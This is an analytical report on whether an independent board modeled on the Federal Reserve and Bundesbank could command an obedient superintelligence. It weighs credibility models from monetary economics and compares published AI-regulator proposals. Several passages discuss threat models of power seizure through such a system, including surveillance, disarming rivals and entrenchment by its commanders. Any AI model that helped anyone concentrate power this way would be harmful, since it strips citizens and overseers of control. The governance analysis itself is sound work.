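# An independent agency modeled on central banks as commander of a superintelligence

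## What the proposal is and what it borrows from central banks

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Nobody has built one yet, though VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, describe the leading American AI companies as racing frantically to do so. Much of the writing on superintelligence is about whether people could control such a system. Even if they could, the state that owned it would still have to decide who gives it instructions. An obedient superintelligence, meaning one that reliably carries out the instructions of whoever is authorised to give them, would give that person or body great power.

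The proposal is to give command of a superintelligence, meaning the authority to set and change its goals and standing instructions, to an independent agency. An independent agency is a public body whose heads the government of the day cannot lawfully direct or dismiss at will. Central banks are the best-known examples. Legislatures have let the Federal Reserve in the United States and the Bundesbank in Germany set interest rates, on the theory that an expert board with a legal objective will do it better than politicians facing an election. Under the proposal, an expert board would command the superintelligence and would keep that authority when the government changed.

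### Why elected leaders might be the wrong holders

The head of the elected government is the obvious candidate to command a superintelligence. Voters choose the government and can vote it out, and in most democracies the armed forces already answer to it. According to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, President Trump posted in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* gives a more conventional version of this view, that representative government, rather than companies acting alone, should decide how society manages the risks of the most advanced AI.

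Short terms are one reason for doubt, because a leader who faces voters in two years has reason to favour instructions that bring benefits before the vote, even if greater harm follows. Interest rates create a smaller version of this temptation, since a cut tends to help employment first and raise inflation later. A related problem, which economists call time inconsistency, is that the best promise to make today becomes tempting to break once others have relied on it.

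A graver worry is that leaders would use the system to stay in office. A politician who controls interest rates can gain a little popularity before an election, but one who commands a superintelligence might be able to find and silence the opposition. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer warned that AI would help those who wield it to surveil, deceive and even control populations. They were writing about much weaker systems. An obedient superintelligence would carry out orders to do these things unless its standing instructions forbade them, and whoever holds command can rewrite those instructions.

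Governments can also reverse AI policy quickly. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on their largest training runs, but it lasted only until the presidency changed hands in January 2025, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. *AI Governance* (2026), a paper on the Technology Policy Institute's site, cites the US AI Safety Institute, which the government dismantled and repurposed in less than two years. Both examples concern rules for developers. If command of a superintelligence changed hands, the new commander could within a day alter the goals of a system already at work across the economy and the armed forces.

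Elections are only one cause of such swings, so a board that outlasts elections would also have to withstand pressure between them. In June 2026, US export controls led the AI company Anthropic to temporarily disable its two best models. By July, the same administration was weighing an independent regulator, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal (2026). On 30 September, it settled on a voluntary pact with AI companies, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Weeks later, VandeHei and Allen report, it told the companies that notifying the government of security incidents was "not optional".

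There is also a case for letting a new government reverse its predecessor's decisions. Voters who dislike what a government does with a superintelligence can elect another to undo it, and that ability is much of what an election gives them. A protected board would take some of it away. This loss is usually called a democratic deficit, meaning a gap between the power a body holds and the means citizens have to direct, question or replace it.

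### Commanding, regulating and auditing

Most published plans for an "AI board" concern a job other than command, though the word "govern" is used for both. Suppose a state owns an obedient superintelligence. The person or body that tells it to develop vaccines, stay out of foreign computer networks and refuse certain kinds of request holds command. A regulator decides whether the company that built the system trained and tested it safely enough, and may forbid its release. An auditor examines records and reports whether others, including the developer and the holder of command, kept to the rules. To check the holder of command, for instance, an auditor can compare the instructions that reached the system with the votes that approved them.

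Even among regulators, one body often sets the rules and another checks compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to set minimum safety standards and independent assessors to verify that developers meet them. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, likewise argues that AI companies already have internal procedures but lack a written standard and independent auditors to inspect those procedures.

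The distinction between regulating AI and commanding a superintelligence affects how much protection from politics an agency should have. A regulator can mostly just stop things, so politicians who cannot pressure it lose the chance to hurry a release or block a rival's product. A commander decides what the superintelligence does, so politicians who cannot pressure the commander lose control of the most capable instrument the state owns. Good reasons for shielding a regulator from politics may therefore not justify shielding a commander.

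### How the law protects a central bank

A central bank's independence consists of separate legal provisions, and a legislature can grant some without the rest. The Federal Reserve has nearly all of them.

Like a central bank, the agency would have a mandate, meaning an objective set by the legislature. Congress has told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Economists distinguish goal independence, the freedom to choose the objective, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose only how to reach an objective set by others. Formally, the Federal Reserve has only instrument independence. But the law does not define stable prices, and in 2012 the Federal Reserve itself set a target of 2 per cent inflation, so its loose mandate let it choose part of its own goal. A loose mandate would matter far more with a superintelligence.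 If a legislature told a board to use the system "for the security and welfare of the people", the board could decide nearly every disputed question in politics.

The seven members of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors serve fixed fourteen-year terms that expire one at a time. A governor who serves a full term will usually outlast in office the president who made the appointment, and by law is not eligible for reappointment.

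Long terms would do little to protect an agency's heads if the president could cut them short. For-cause removal allows dismissal only for a stated and reviewable reason such as misconduct, while at-will removal also allows dismissal over a policy disagreement. A legislature that cannot dismiss an agency's heads can still put pressure on the agency by cutting its budget. The Federal Reserve funds itself, mainly from interest on the securities it holds, so it does not depend on an annual vote in Congress.

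Interest rates are set by a committee of twelve, the seven governors and five presidents of the regional Reserve Banks. An outsider would have to sway several members by threat or favour to change the result, and any of the others could dissent in public. Another argument for a committee is that a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives, which is why Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, prefers five members to a single head for a US AI regulator.

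Published reasons and testimony let outsiders judge whether the governors are keeping to the mandate, while the other features shield the governors. The committee issues a statement after each meeting and minutes three weeks later, and the chair appears before Congress twice a year. This scrutiny is one of the conditions of the governors' protection, and some critics consider the conditions too weak. Katz and Miran (2024), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, call for shorter terms for governors and for letting the president remove them at will, with stronger regional banks as a counterweight. They think a central bank's need for democratic legitimacy contradicts its need for freedom from short-term politics, and they doubt that anyone can take the politics out of the Federal Reserve.

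Some countries also give the government or legislature a legal power to override the agency on a particular decision. An override narrows the democratic deficit without giving ministers day-to-day control, but a government that used it often would leave the agency with little independence.

All these devices are promises in a statute, and an agency's actual independence, meaning how others treat it in practice, can differ from the legal independence the statute promises. OpenAI's nonprofit board, a private-sector example, existed to check the chief executive but, in Gadinis's words, "dissolved on contact with him". An agency can also be more independent in practice than in law. Sunstein suggests that, if Congress could not lawfully protect the members of an AI commission from dismissal, a president might publicly agree to dismiss them only for cause. No court would enforce the pledge, but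 it could still matter.

### The model board

To test the idea on a specific design, this report uses a model board that closely follows the Federal Reserve. Its seven members serve staggered fourteen-year terms, and the president can dismiss them only for cause. The board has its own funding and decides by majority vote what instructions to give the superintelligence, so four votes carry any decision, including one to change the system's goals. The design does not require the board to publish its reasons or testify in public, because some of its instructions would be military or diplomatic secrets.

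Staggered terms protect the agency by limiting how quickly one president can appoint a majority of its members. With seven seats and fourteen-year terms, one seat falls vacant every two years. If the president fills each vacancy with the Senate's consent, as at the Federal Reserve, a president who serves one four-year term names two of the seven members. A president needs two full terms to be sure of naming four. If the first vacancy comes a year after the inauguration, the next three follow in years three, five and seven, so the president's appointees form a majority only during the last year in office.

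That majority lasts until year 15, counted from the same inauguration, when the first of the four appointees' terms expires. The others expire in years 17, 19 and 21. The next president takes office in year 8, but the vacancies in years 9, 11 and 13 are all for seats held by members appointed before the first president took office. Staggered terms thus delay a president's influence over the board but also prolong it, so a country could spend almost two presidencies under a commander that an earlier president chose. The appointees need not vote as that president would like, and long terms exist partly to make them less likely to. A party could also gain four seats through two one-term presidents in a row.

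Early departures let a president appoint members faster than the schedule intends. If two members resign before their terms end during a president's first term, the president fills those seats as well as the two regular vacancies and has four appointees within four years. If for-cause protection fails, the president can dismiss the whole board at once, and only the Senate's pace in confirming replacements limits how fast a new majority forms. The eight-year figure therefore depends on the rule on dismissal. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* made it much more doubtful that US law would uphold such a rule for a board of this kind.

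The design also assumes that someone can identify the experts. Central banks recruit from an established profession with shared methods. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that expertise in the large-scale risks of AI is far less settled than expertise in nuclear safety, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. Technical knowledge may not be the right qualification either. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, would like Turing Award winners on the board of an AI standards body, while Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would look for judgement, political savvy and skill in adversarial oversight. Thomas's criteria seem better suited to a body that commands a superintelligence, because choosing its goals means ranking the things people want, and computer scientists have no special authority on that.

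A small pool of experts increases the risk of capture, in which an agency drifts into serving the industry, profession or officials it deals with instead of its mandate. Many of the people who understood the system best would have worked for the company that built it, and some would hope to work there again. Protecting the agency's members from dismissal does not prevent capture and can make it worse, since a government that noticed the drift could not remove the members responsible.

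### The nearest published proposals

Bremmer and Suleyman's 2023 essay was an influential early comparison between AI governance and finance. They proposed "technoprudentialism", modeled on macroprudential policy, the part of financial regulation that tries to keep the whole system stable. They drew on the examples of the Financial Stability Board, the Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund. A Geotechnology Stability Board would pool expertise, respond to AI crises and have authority to take down an extremely dangerous online model or direct national authorities to do so. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023), a one-page summary from Bremmer's consultancy, places this kind of governance "above" geopolitics, but the essay leaves states a final veto over policy. The board would regulate AI and coordinate responses to crises, but it would never tell an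 AI system what to do. The same is true of the international authority proposed in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which would inspect and audit the largest projects and restrict their deployment, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) oversees nuclear energy.

By 2026 company leaders were proposing their own designs for a regulator, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a model's release. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred a US-led international forum, again modeled on the IAEA. Hassabis wanted a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organization that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

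In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes a standards body that would test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking and help with biological weapons. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass the tests to enter the US market, and the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger called for it. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wanted a majority of the board to be independent and the body to be operating before the end of the year.

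Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a similar plan inside the administration. Sources quoted in Claims Journal said the SEC would supervise the new body, while Gadinis wrote two months later that a Treasury official would. The administration circulated a draft executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had made no headway.

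Thomas's version of the FINRA idea is the most detailed, and it borrows several protections from central banks. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove a member. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A charge on providers of computing power would fund the work. Thomas considers this arrangement the best protection from partisan swings now that the heads of federal agencies have lost theirs, because a president cannot dismiss the board of a private nonprofit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, however, compares industry funding to bond issuers' payments to the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. It also warns of "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's attention moves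 away from public priorities.

The private route would be of little use for command. Thomas explains that under US constitutional doctrine, a private body's rules cannot take effect until a government agency approves them. If the same principle covered orders to a state's superintelligence, a supervisor answerable to the president would have to approve each order, which would return control to the president. If it did not, a private body would command the most powerful system in the country. An article in Lawfare recommends the independent agency as a pattern for safety teams inside AI companies, which would be insulated from the chief executive as an agency is from the president.

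Lumiere's little-known draft, *A civic framework for the age of AI*, is the closest match to the model board in form. It proposes a Federal AI Safety Commission of seven Senate-confirmed members with staggered fourteen-year terms, removal only for cause and its own source of funds. The commission differs from the model board mainly in its job, which would be to certify advanced models before release, monitor new risks and publish safety assessments. Sunstein's five-member commission would likewise make rules, demand disclosures and impose penalties on companies.

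In her report, Hastings-Woodhouse considers circumstances closer to those in which command would matter. She imagines that the US government has brought the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks, into a single project under its control. An act of Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts binding authority over that project. The method of appointment comes from two nuclear safety bodies, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For the first, the president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

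Engineers would have to bring this board a safety case before the main training run, after it, before any use inside the project, and before the system gains access to further data, computers or other systems. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the next step is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step. The president could also order a halt to training without the board's agreement.

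These large powers stop short of command, since the board could refuse to let a superintelligence run but could not choose what it was for. As far as possible, the board would rule on technical safety and leave the strategic use of the system to "the wider policy establishment" and a special division for geopolitics. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a board with authority over both would concentrate too much power. She concedes that safety and strategy are hard to separate, because fear of a foreign rival can affect how much risk a board will accept, and because a decision to let the system make intelligence forecasts involves both.

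One recent proposal does give a board command. Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill's research group, published *AGI and World Government* in January 2026 as part of a series on international AGI projects. The paper notes that any project that builds AGI must decide what constitution or specification the system will follow. It says the most obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to have ultimate authority, both when the constitution is unclear and when somebody wants to change it. It then argues that such a board could become a de facto world government.

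A companion piece, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), supplies the voting rules. Governors would represent the countries that hold more than 1 per cent of the investment, and votes would be allocated by equity. The United States would have 52 per cent, enough to pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, including the system's fundamental goals and its deployment, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The draft treaty lists nine founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five others. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. The charter would be explicitly temporary, with a permanent settlement due within five years of AGI arriving or by 2045, whichever came first.

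Forethought's board would do the same job as the model board but with almost none of its protections. Its governors represent governments, so a US election would presumably change how 52 per cent of the votes are cast. Its safeguard is that several governments must agree, so if one turns authoritarian, the others can resist. The two designs also work on different timescales. A member who joined the model board on the day AGI arrived could serve for fourteen years, nearly three times as long as Forethought would let its whole arrangement stand without renegotiation.

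None of these proposals gives command of a superintelligence to an independent agency. Lumiere's commission has the protections of an independent agency but would not command a superintelligence. Forethought's board would, but it lacks those protections. No plan that combines the two appears to have been published, although the literature is growing quickly and one may exist.

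## Why governments delegate: the credibility argument and its limits

The main economic argument for independent central banks is credibility. When a government that sets interest rates promises low inflation, people may not believe it, even if the promise is sincere. They may believe the same promise from an agency that the government cannot direct. Economists developed this argument in small mathematical models between 1977 and 1992. Applying it to the command of a superintelligence means relying on the assumptions of those models, some of which fit interest rates much better.

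### Promises that become tempting to break

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) illustrates time inconsistency with a flood plain where the government would rather nobody built houses. If the government could convince people that it would never pay for dams and levees, nobody would build there. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams. Patents pose the same problem. A government encourages invention by promising inventors a temporary monopoly, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it.

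The government in these examples can be honest and far-sighted. Kydland and Prescott wrote that their case against discretion does not depend on policymakers being "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where no group has an interest in exploiting another. The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's 2004 Nobel Prize gives tax rates as another example of the problem.

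Their best-known application is to inflation. Workers and employers agree on wages in advance, according to the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, employers hire more people, and output rises. In symbols,

y = π − πᵉ + ε

where y is output compared with its normal level, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and ε is an outside shock, which is negative for something like a jump in oil prices. Suppose that society wants low inflation and output somewhat above normal, so that its loss in any year is

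L = π² + λ(y − k)²

Here k is how far above its normal level society would like output to be, and λ is the weight society puts on output relative to inflation. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, explain that the normal level can be too low because income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work. Their loss function is very similar but uses unemployment instead of output.

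Suppose λ = 1, k = 2 and there is no shock. The government announces zero inflation and people believe it. If it keeps its word, output stays at its normal level, two points short of what society wants, and the loss is 0² + (0 − 2)² = 4. But once employers and workers have fixed wages, inflation of 1 would raise output by 1 and reduce the loss to 1² + (1 − 2)² = 2. Society would be better off that year, so even a government that cared only about its citizens would be tempted to break its word.

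Inflation raises output only when it is higher than people expect. If they expect inflation of 1, the government's best choice is 1.5, and if they expect 1.5, it is 1.75. The process settles at 2, where still higher inflation would do more harm than the extra output would do good. People then expect the inflation they get, so output is at its normal level and the loss is 2² + (0 − 2)² = 8. A government free to do what is best each year therefore leaves society with twice the loss of a government that cannot break its word. *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, a recent paper by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, uses a much more detailed model and also finds a large loss from the inability to commit.

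Governments also have a financial motive for surprise inflation, because it reduces the real value of their debt. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) puts the US public debt in 1981 at about $1 trillion, so each extra percentage point of surprise inflation saved the government about $10 billion. The Federal Reserve raised about $8 billion that year by creating money.

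Because discretion caused the problem, Kydland and Prescott proposed rules rather than an independent central bank. They preferred rules simple enough that anyone could see when a policymaker departed from them. They suggested, for example, that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal policy rules that would take effect only after a two-year delay.

### Lost reputation as a deterrent

Barro and Gordon asked whether concern for reputation could replace an enforced rule. In their model, a government that surprises the public loses the public's trust for one period and then regains it. In the example above, breaking the promise reduces the loss by 2 this year, but next year people expect inflation of 2 and the loss is 8 instead of 4. A government will keep its promise if it gives next year's loss at least half the weight of this year's.

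Under Barro and Gordon's slightly different loss function, the lowest inflation rate that reputation can support is above zero but below the rate that discretion would produce. It is about a twentieth of the discretionary rate if the government gives the next period nine-tenths of the weight of the present one, and a third if it gives the next period half the weight.

The deterrent weakens when the government gives less weight to the future, which is partly why Barro and Gordon expected high inflation in wartime. It fails entirely if everyone knows which period will be the last. Nobody can punish a breach in that period, so the government will commit one. The public foresees this, so the government has no reputation to protect in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

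### A banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) argues that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. If the banker's λ is 0.25 and society's is 1, people expect, and get, inflation of 0.5 instead of 2, because they know the banker is less inclined to create surprise inflation. By society's own preferences the loss is 0.5² + (0 − 2)² = 4.25, almost as good as the 4 that a kept promise would bring. The banker achieves this by acting on their own preferences, without having to resist temptation.

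The drawback is that the conservative banker responds weakly to shocks. Without a policy response, a shock of ε = −4 would cut output by 4 points. An official who shared society's preferences would let inflation rise by 2 points, halving the fall in output. The conservative banker would let inflation rise by only 0.8 points, and output would fall by 3.2 points.

The appointment is still worthwhile if shocks are usually small enough. With these numbers, the banker does better on average than the elected government unless the standard deviation of shocks exceeds about 4.6. A banker who cared only about inflation would do worse than this moderate one once the standard deviation exceeded about 0.9. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal central banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

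Svensson later showed, in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, that a well-chosen target can do better than a conservative banker, at least where a slump in one year does not carry over into the next. Suppose the central banker shares society's λ of 1, but the mandate sets an inflation target of −2. The temptation to raise output adds two points, so inflation averages zero, and the banker still responds to shocks as society would like. This works only if the legislature can state the objective as a number.

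Delegation can also remove instability that elections create. Lossani, Natale and Tirelli (1996), in *Macroeconomics and Politics Revisited*, consider two parties that differ in how much they dislike inflation. Suppose one has a λ of 1, the other has a λ of 0.25, and each is equally likely to win. Workers and employers who set wages before the election expect inflation of about 1.1, an average of what each party would produce. If the party that cares more about output wins, inflation is about 1.5 and output rises by about half a point. If its opponent wins, inflation is about 0.6 and output falls by about half a point. Under an independent bank, inflation does not depend on who wins, so the election does not cause a boom or a slump.

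This is the part of the economic literature closest to the case for a superintelligence whose commander does not change with each election. It may also explain why industrial countries with independent central banks tend to have lower inflation but not more variable output.

### Letting the government overrule the bank

In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann addressed the banker's weak response to shocks by letting the government overrule the banker, but with a deterrent. This might be public embarrassment or the trouble of a legal procedure like those Canada, Australia and Britain have enacted. The table applies the idea to the example, holding expected inflation at 0.5, and compares the conservative banker's choice with that of a government that shares society's preferences.

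| | Ordinary times (ε = 0) | Crisis (ε = −4) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation the banker chooses | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Output under the banker | 0 | −3.2 |
| Society's loss under the banker | 4.25 | 28.7 |
| Inflation the government would choose | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Output under the government | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| Society's loss under the government | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| Gain from overruling | 1.1 | 7.6 |

If overruling costs the government 3, it leaves the banker alone in ordinary times and has reason to step in only after the shock.

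In Lohmann's full model, which Lossani and colleagues build on, the banker can work out what the government will do and prefers a partial concession to losing control of policy. After the shock, the banker therefore raises inflation to about 2.0 instead of 1.3. At that rate the government would gain exactly 3 by overruling the banker, which only matches the cost, so it does not overrule. The government's power to overrule changes the policy even though the government never uses it.

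Workers and employers foresee these concessions, so expected inflation is a little above 0.5. If a shock of −4 and a favourable shock of the same size each occurred one year in ten, expected inflation would be about 0.6.

A record without any overruling is therefore weak evidence of independence, since a banker who always concedes just enough will have the same record. Lossani and colleagues think the model describes the Federal Reserve well, because political pressure on it has been strongest in bad economic times. Outsiders can at least see an interest rate decision and argue about whether the bank gave way. But the model board need not publish its instructions, so it could yield to a president without outsiders knowing.

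Even after delegating, the government still has to keep its promise to leave the banker in place. Rogoff took the legislature's ability to delegate for granted, and Lohmann assumed a cost of overruling without explaining where it came from. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on limits to power, recounts Douglass North and Barry Weingast's explanation of how the English state made its promises credible. Before 1688 the Crown often broke the terms of its loans, so wary lenders made credit expensive. Afterwards, changes to major taxes and loan terms needed Parliament's consent. Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a monarch who cheated, and it funded the state for one who did not, so neither side gained by abandoning the arrangement.

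Parliament's threat was credible because the country had just replaced a king. Someone in command of a superintelligence might face no opponent able to make such a threat, and then the arrangement would not be self-enforcing.

### Which tasks suit delegation

Time inconsistency cannot be a sufficient reason to delegate, because it also affects taxation, which legislatures have kept for themselves. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alesina and Tabellini compare politicians, who want enough votes to win re-election, with bureaucrats, who want a reputation for competence. The bureaucrat's motive serves the public better on technical tasks, where ability matters more than effort, and on tasks where people are very unsure whether the person in charge has the ability. For tasks that redistribute, Alesina and Tabellini find no general answer, because much depends on how the law can instruct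 the bureaucrat, but they do find that politicians want to keep control of redistribution whether or not that is best for society.

A 2004 draft of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* adds that politicians do better where the public's future preferences are uncertain and flexibility is valuable, and where a good decision has to fit with other policies and compensate the losers. Bureaucrats do better where time inconsistency is a problem, or where small but powerful groups have a large stake in the outcome. Setting interest rates suits a bureaucrat on most of these counts, because the work is technical, the temptation to inflate is real, and the public's dislike of high inflation is fairly stable.

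Politicians may choose which tasks to delegate for reasons other than credibility. In a 2005 paper, Alesina and Tabellini argue that politicians delegate risky tasks so that they have someone else to blame, and keep tasks such as trade policy that attract campaign contributions. On this account, central banks are independent partly because politicians can blame them.

Alan Blinder, an economist who moved from President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers to the vice chairmanship of the Federal Reserve in 1994, asked why independence should stop at central banks. In a 1997 Foreign Affairs essay, *Is Government Too Political?*, he contrasted the Federal Reserve with the White House, where discussions might begin with which option was best for the public but soon turned to politics. The usual reasons for shielding the Federal Reserve are that monetary policy is technical, that it takes a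 long time to work, and that its harms tend to come before its benefits. Blinder thought these reasons applied to much else in government, including taxation. Congress could set the broad aims of the tax system and leave the details to an independent body. His argument is mainly about technical decisions and leaves value judgements to elected politicians.

Helm, Hepburn and Mash (2003) applied the same reasoning to climate policy in *Credible carbon policy*, which proposed an independent agency modeled on the central bank. As they explain in *Time Inconsistent Environmental Policy and Optimal Delegation*, a government can set a high carbon tax to persuade firms to invest in low-carbon technology. Once the firms have spent the money, the government can cut the tax to lower energy prices or win votes, so firms that expect a cut do not invest. Kydland and Prescott had already suspected in 1977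 that fear of future price controls was discouraging investment in new sources of oil.

A carbon agency would at least have measurable targets, such as tonnes of emissions or the price of a permit. Even so, governments have been reluctant to delegate the decision. Britain's Climate Change Committee, created in 2008, advises on limits to national emissions, but ministers and Parliament set them.

### Promises about a superintelligence

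A state about to acquire an obedient superintelligence has good reason to promise that it will not use the system to attack or coerce its rivals. Rivals who believe the promise have less reason to race, to sabotage data centres or to strike first. But once they have relied on it and fallen behind, the state may be able to disarm them with little loss to itself, and could sincerely believe that doing so would make its citizens safer. As with inflation, the expectation of a breach is itself harmful, because rivals who foresee one will race or sabotage even if the state would never have attacked.

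The owner might also promise to share the wealth the system creates with workers it replaces and with countries that supply chips, energy or land. These groups make sacrifices they cannot undo. Afterwards the owner needs them much less, just as a government no longer needs to attract investors who have already built their wind farms.

A promise not to interfere with elections is similarly important within a country. Opposition parties can accept the system's creation, and a governing party can give up office, if each expects a fair chance to return to power. But an incumbent that commands the system will be tempted to break the promise when it is about to lose. If the parties expect the promise to be broken, each has a reason to break it first.

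The credibility argument therefore has some force here, at least for leaders who mean these promises when they make them. A board whose members disliked attacking rivals more than the public did would resemble Rogoff's banker, and foreign governments might believe a promise from it that they would not believe from a president. Like the banker, it might also respond too little to a shock, in this case a surprise attack on the country. If a leader intends from the start to rig elections, delegation helps only if someone else chooses the board.

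The comparison with central banks is weaker when it comes to targets. Statistical agencies publish inflation figures every month, and anyone can compare them with a target of 2 per cent. No statistic measures how well a board has used a superintelligence for the country's security and welfare, so the board could neglect that objective for years and always have an explanation. Svensson's solution is also unavailable, because a legislature would have no numerical target that it could adjust to correct the board's bias.

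Commanding a superintelligence also redistributes power and wealth. Setting interest rates does too, since a cut helps borrowers at the expense of savers, but the legislature can offset much of that effect through taxes and benefits. The goals of a superintelligence could decide which industries and regions prosper and which countries are secure, and there might be no other institution able to help the losers. By the criteria in Alesina and Tabellini's draft, powerful interests and time inconsistency favour a board, while the need to compensate losers and uncertainty about preferences favour politicians. Members of the model board would serve fourteen-year terms, and few people can say now what they will want from a superintelligence in even ten years.

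If Alesina and Tabellini are right that politicians prefer to keep control of redistributive policy, few governments would willingly hand over command of a superintelligence. They might delegate only the decisions they wanted someone else to be blamed for, such as shutting down a popular but dangerous service.

Reputation does little to deter the gravest breaches. A government that breaks its word on inflation still faces the same public a year later, but one that used a superintelligence to disarm its rivals, or to make itself impossible to remove, might face nobody able to punish it. That is the final period in Barro and Gordon's model, and knowing that it may come undermines earlier promises. In the worked example, the punishment of 4 outweighed the gain of 2 only because there was a next year. Lohmann's cost of overruling has a similar limit. A cost of 3 restrains a government that would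 usually gain 1.1, but hardly any political embarrassment could outweigh the prospect of permanent power.

Board members would face these temptations too. A central banker who abandons the mandate can cause inflation or a recession, but cannot use interest rates to stop the legislature from changing the law. Four members of the model board could instruct the superintelligence to protect their own positions. Rogoff's remedy depends on the banker having known preferences and little to gain personally from the job, but board members would have far more to gain from commanding a superintelligence.

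### A board confined to a few prohibitions

The strongest reply is to give the board a much smaller job. Elected leaders would direct the superintelligence for most purposes, and the board would hold them to a short list of prohibitions. The list might forbid a first attack on another state without a vote of the legislature, any access to voting systems, and any departure from a published formula for sharing revenue. An outside auditor could check the system's instructions against the list. The elected government would still make nearly all the choices about who gains and who loses, and the board would need no general theory of the public good.

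Such a list comes close to the simple rules that Kydland and Prescott wanted. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2002) also supports it. The paper studies a central bank that knows things about the economy that the public does not. Discretion lets the bank use its knowledge, but it also lets the bank pass off a breach as a response to news. The paper's solution is a legal cap on inflation, with the bank free to choose any rate below it. The stronger the temptation to inflate is compared with the value of the bank's private knowledge, the less freedom the law should allow. By that reasoning, no one should have discretion over the few matters in which a superintelligence's owner faces the most serious temptation.

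Prohibitions might work better on an obedient superintelligence than on a central bank. A law against high inflation works only if officials obey it or courts enforce it. An obedient superintelligence would refuse any order that its standing instructions forbade, so nobody would need to deter a breach by threatening a loss of reputation.

The weak point would then be the authority to change the standing instructions. The law could require the board's consent to any change in the prohibitions and impose Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay before it takes effect. Rivals and opposition parties would have warning before a promise lapsed, and in many countries an election might come first. The board could only veto changes to a few instructions and would not command the superintelligence.

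Even a short list would require judgement. A ban on access to voting systems would not stop a leader from ordering millions of personalized campaign messages, and a broader ban would need someone to decide when public information becomes campaigning. A ban on first attacks would not settle whether the system may disable a missile that is about to launch. The revenue formula is easy to check only if the owner cannot book the revenue elsewhere.

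Emergencies are even harder to handle. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be slow to change "in all but emergency situations", and Lohmann's override is meant for crises. But the owner of a superintelligence is most tempted to attack a rival during a crisis, and a leader who is about to lose an election has a motive to declare one. If the government decides what counts as an emergency, it can escape the prohibitions by declaring one, but letting the board decide gives it back much of the discretion that the short list took away.

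## The Bundesbank, 1957 to 1998

The Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, is the strongest case for an independent board. For four decades it pursued one main objective, kept inflation lower than most of its peers did, and defied several chancellors who wanted cheaper credit. Yet an ordinary majority in parliament could legally have ended its independence at any time. None did, and the reasons are relevant to whether a board in command of a superintelligence would last.

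### The Act of 1957

The bank owed its independence to the Allies. In 1948 the occupying powers set up its predecessor, the Bank deutscher Länder, modeled on the Federal Reserve, and kept a veto over its decisions that they never used. Kennedy (1998), in *The Bundesbank*, recounts that the finance minister, Fritz Schäffer, later proposed handing the veto to the federal government. Konrad Adenauer, the first chancellor, also wanted control of the bank, but the economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, opposed this, and they argued for six years.

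A public quarrel in 1956 did much to settle the matter. *A State Within the State* (Berger and de Haan, 1997) describes how the bank decided to raise interest rates in March, while the governing coalition was preparing to spend heavily before an election. The government used its power to suspend the decision for eight days. In May, Erhard and Schäffer, who by then agreed with the bank, attended a meeting of its council and openly backed another increase. Adenauer told a meeting of industrialists in Cologne that he would discipline the two ministers and the bank. Nearly every German newspaper sided with the bank, as did the financial sector and even small-business groups. Adenauer gave in by the end of the month.

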